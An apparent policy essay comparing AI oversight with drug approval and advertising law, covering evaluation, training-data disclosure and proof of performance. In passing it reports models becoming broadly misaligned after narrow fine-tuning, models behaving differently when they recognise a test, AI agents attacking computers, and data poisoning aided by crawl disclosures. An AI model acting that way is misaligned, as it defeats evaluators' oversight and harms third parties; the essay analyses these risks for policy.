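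### The comparison with medicines

Medicines offer a precedent for judging a product by its results. Psychiatrists don't fully understand how lithium steadies patients' moods, but trials show that it does. However, a drug's maker must also tell the regulator what the drug contains and how it is made, so the precedent doesn't support ignoring the ingredients.

The comparison works well for one product with one use. The Swedish mammography trial tested Transpara much as researchers would test a drug, and the hospital could run a smaller trial of its software. Raji and colleagues suggest that AI failures are most visible in health care partly because the field already had rigorous ways to evaluate products. They also note that the FDA's guidance on medical software strongly emphasizes performance.

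General-purpose models are much harder to fit into this system. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions and doses. Doctors may prescribe it for something else, but often with weaker evidence. Nearly every use of a chatbot resembles this off-label prescribing.

Updates cause a second problem. The maker of a generic drug can usually avoid repeating the original trials by showing that its pill delivers the same substance into the blood at the same rate. No comparable measurement can show that an updated model will behave like its predecessor. GPT-4o, for example, became broadly misaligned after further training on bad advice in a single field. Unlike a drug, a model can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

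Drug approval trials measure effects on the people who take the drug, and those people can refuse it. But an AI agent can attack the computer of someone who has never used AI, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that individuals can't opt out of AI's effects on society. Overuse of antibiotics also harms other patients by breeding resistant bacteria, and approval trials don't measure that harm either.

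Bommasani and colleagues think the science of AI evaluation is too immature for policy to rely on randomised trials as heavily as medicine does. They would also use simulations, historical cases and reports of harm after release. Medicine also has systems for reporting side effects. Such systems may suit general-purpose AI better than approval trials do, because they don't require anyone to list every use in advance.

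The existing rules also differ in what happens when a company lacks the required evidence:

| Rule | What the company must have | Who sees it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising law | A reasonable basis for each objective claim | The FTC, if it asks | The company must stop making the claim |
| Drug approval | Trials for a stated use, plus details of contents and manufacture | The regulator | The company may not sell the drug |
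| State AI safety laws | A safety framework and a risk summary for each new model | The public, with redactions | A large developer risks a civil penalty |
| EU public summary | A completed form about training data | The public | The developer risks a fine |

Workado could keep selling its detector as long as it dropped the unsupported claims. Applying the drug rule to frontier models would be far stricter, because a developer would have to withhold a model until it had proved that the model works. That might be practical for a model used in breast screening, but no developer could currently prove that a chatbot works for every use.

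### What each demand costs

Trade secrets are mainly a problem for data disclosure. How a developer filters and mixes its data is probably more sensitive than where the data came from. Test results reveal less, since a score shows little about how the developer achieved it.

Data disclosure also exposes developers to lawsuits, because naming a pirate library as a source gives authors evidence they can use in court. Authors see this as the purpose of the rule, but the legal risk becomes a problem for everyone if developers respond by making their statements vaguer.

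Either kind of disclosure could help attackers. A list of crawled websites could help them choose where to plant poisoned documents, though they can already guess that developers crawl popular sites. Details of a data filter would help them more, because they could write documents that pass it. Developers can limit the risk of disclosing tests of biological and hacking abilities by showing the details only to officials or vetted reviewers.

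Small developers can describe their data with fairly little work, and the best grades for EU data summaries went to developers much smaller than OpenAI. Proving performance can take far more work. If an expert needs five minutes to check each summary of a patient's notes, checking 300 summaries takes 25 hours. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 requires checking 30,000 summaries, which takes 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Anthropic would exempt small developers from its proposed rules. The FTC's approach is more flexible, because a small vendor can make a modest claim that it has the resources to support.

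Requiring a certain score before a company can sell its product also gives the company a strong reason to train for that test. Even without such a rule, companies can choose tests on which their products do well. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its Chinese-to-English machine translation was as accurate as human work. Raji and colleagues recount that outside researchers found it fell short when they judged whole documents or compared it with expert translators. Regulators can keep their test questions secret and replace them often, but that makes it harder to compare one year's models with the next.

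### Disputes about facts and about interests

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Open Future and xAI disagree about whether developers' sources are distinctive enough to be valuable secrets. The EU AI Office could require developers to share, in confidence, complete lists of the domains they crawled, and then compare them. If the lists were nearly identical, the case for keeping them secret would be much weaker. Hospitals could publish their own trial results beside the developers' scores to help show whether high medical benchmark scores predict accurate summaries.

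How dangerous frontier models are is also a factual question, though a harder one. In July 2025 Anthropic acknowledged disagreement about whether and when models could pose catastrophic risks. The Hugging Face break-in and AISI's tests have since strengthened the case for making safety evidence a priority, but they are irrelevant to whether a developer should pay the novelist or tell the public what its data workers earn.

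Those questions depend on whose interests count. A government could know everything about a model's performance and still have to decide whether its developer should have asked for the novelist's consent. People could also agree on the chance of a catastrophe but disagree about how to weigh it against smaller harms already happening to particular people.

The choice between the drug rule and the advertising rule involves both kinds of disagreement. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report found the danger from misalignment low but uncertain. More research could reduce that uncertainty. Holding a model back until the evidence improves would delay benefits for users such as the hospital's doctors and patients, while releasing it sooner would put part of the risk on people who never chose to use it.
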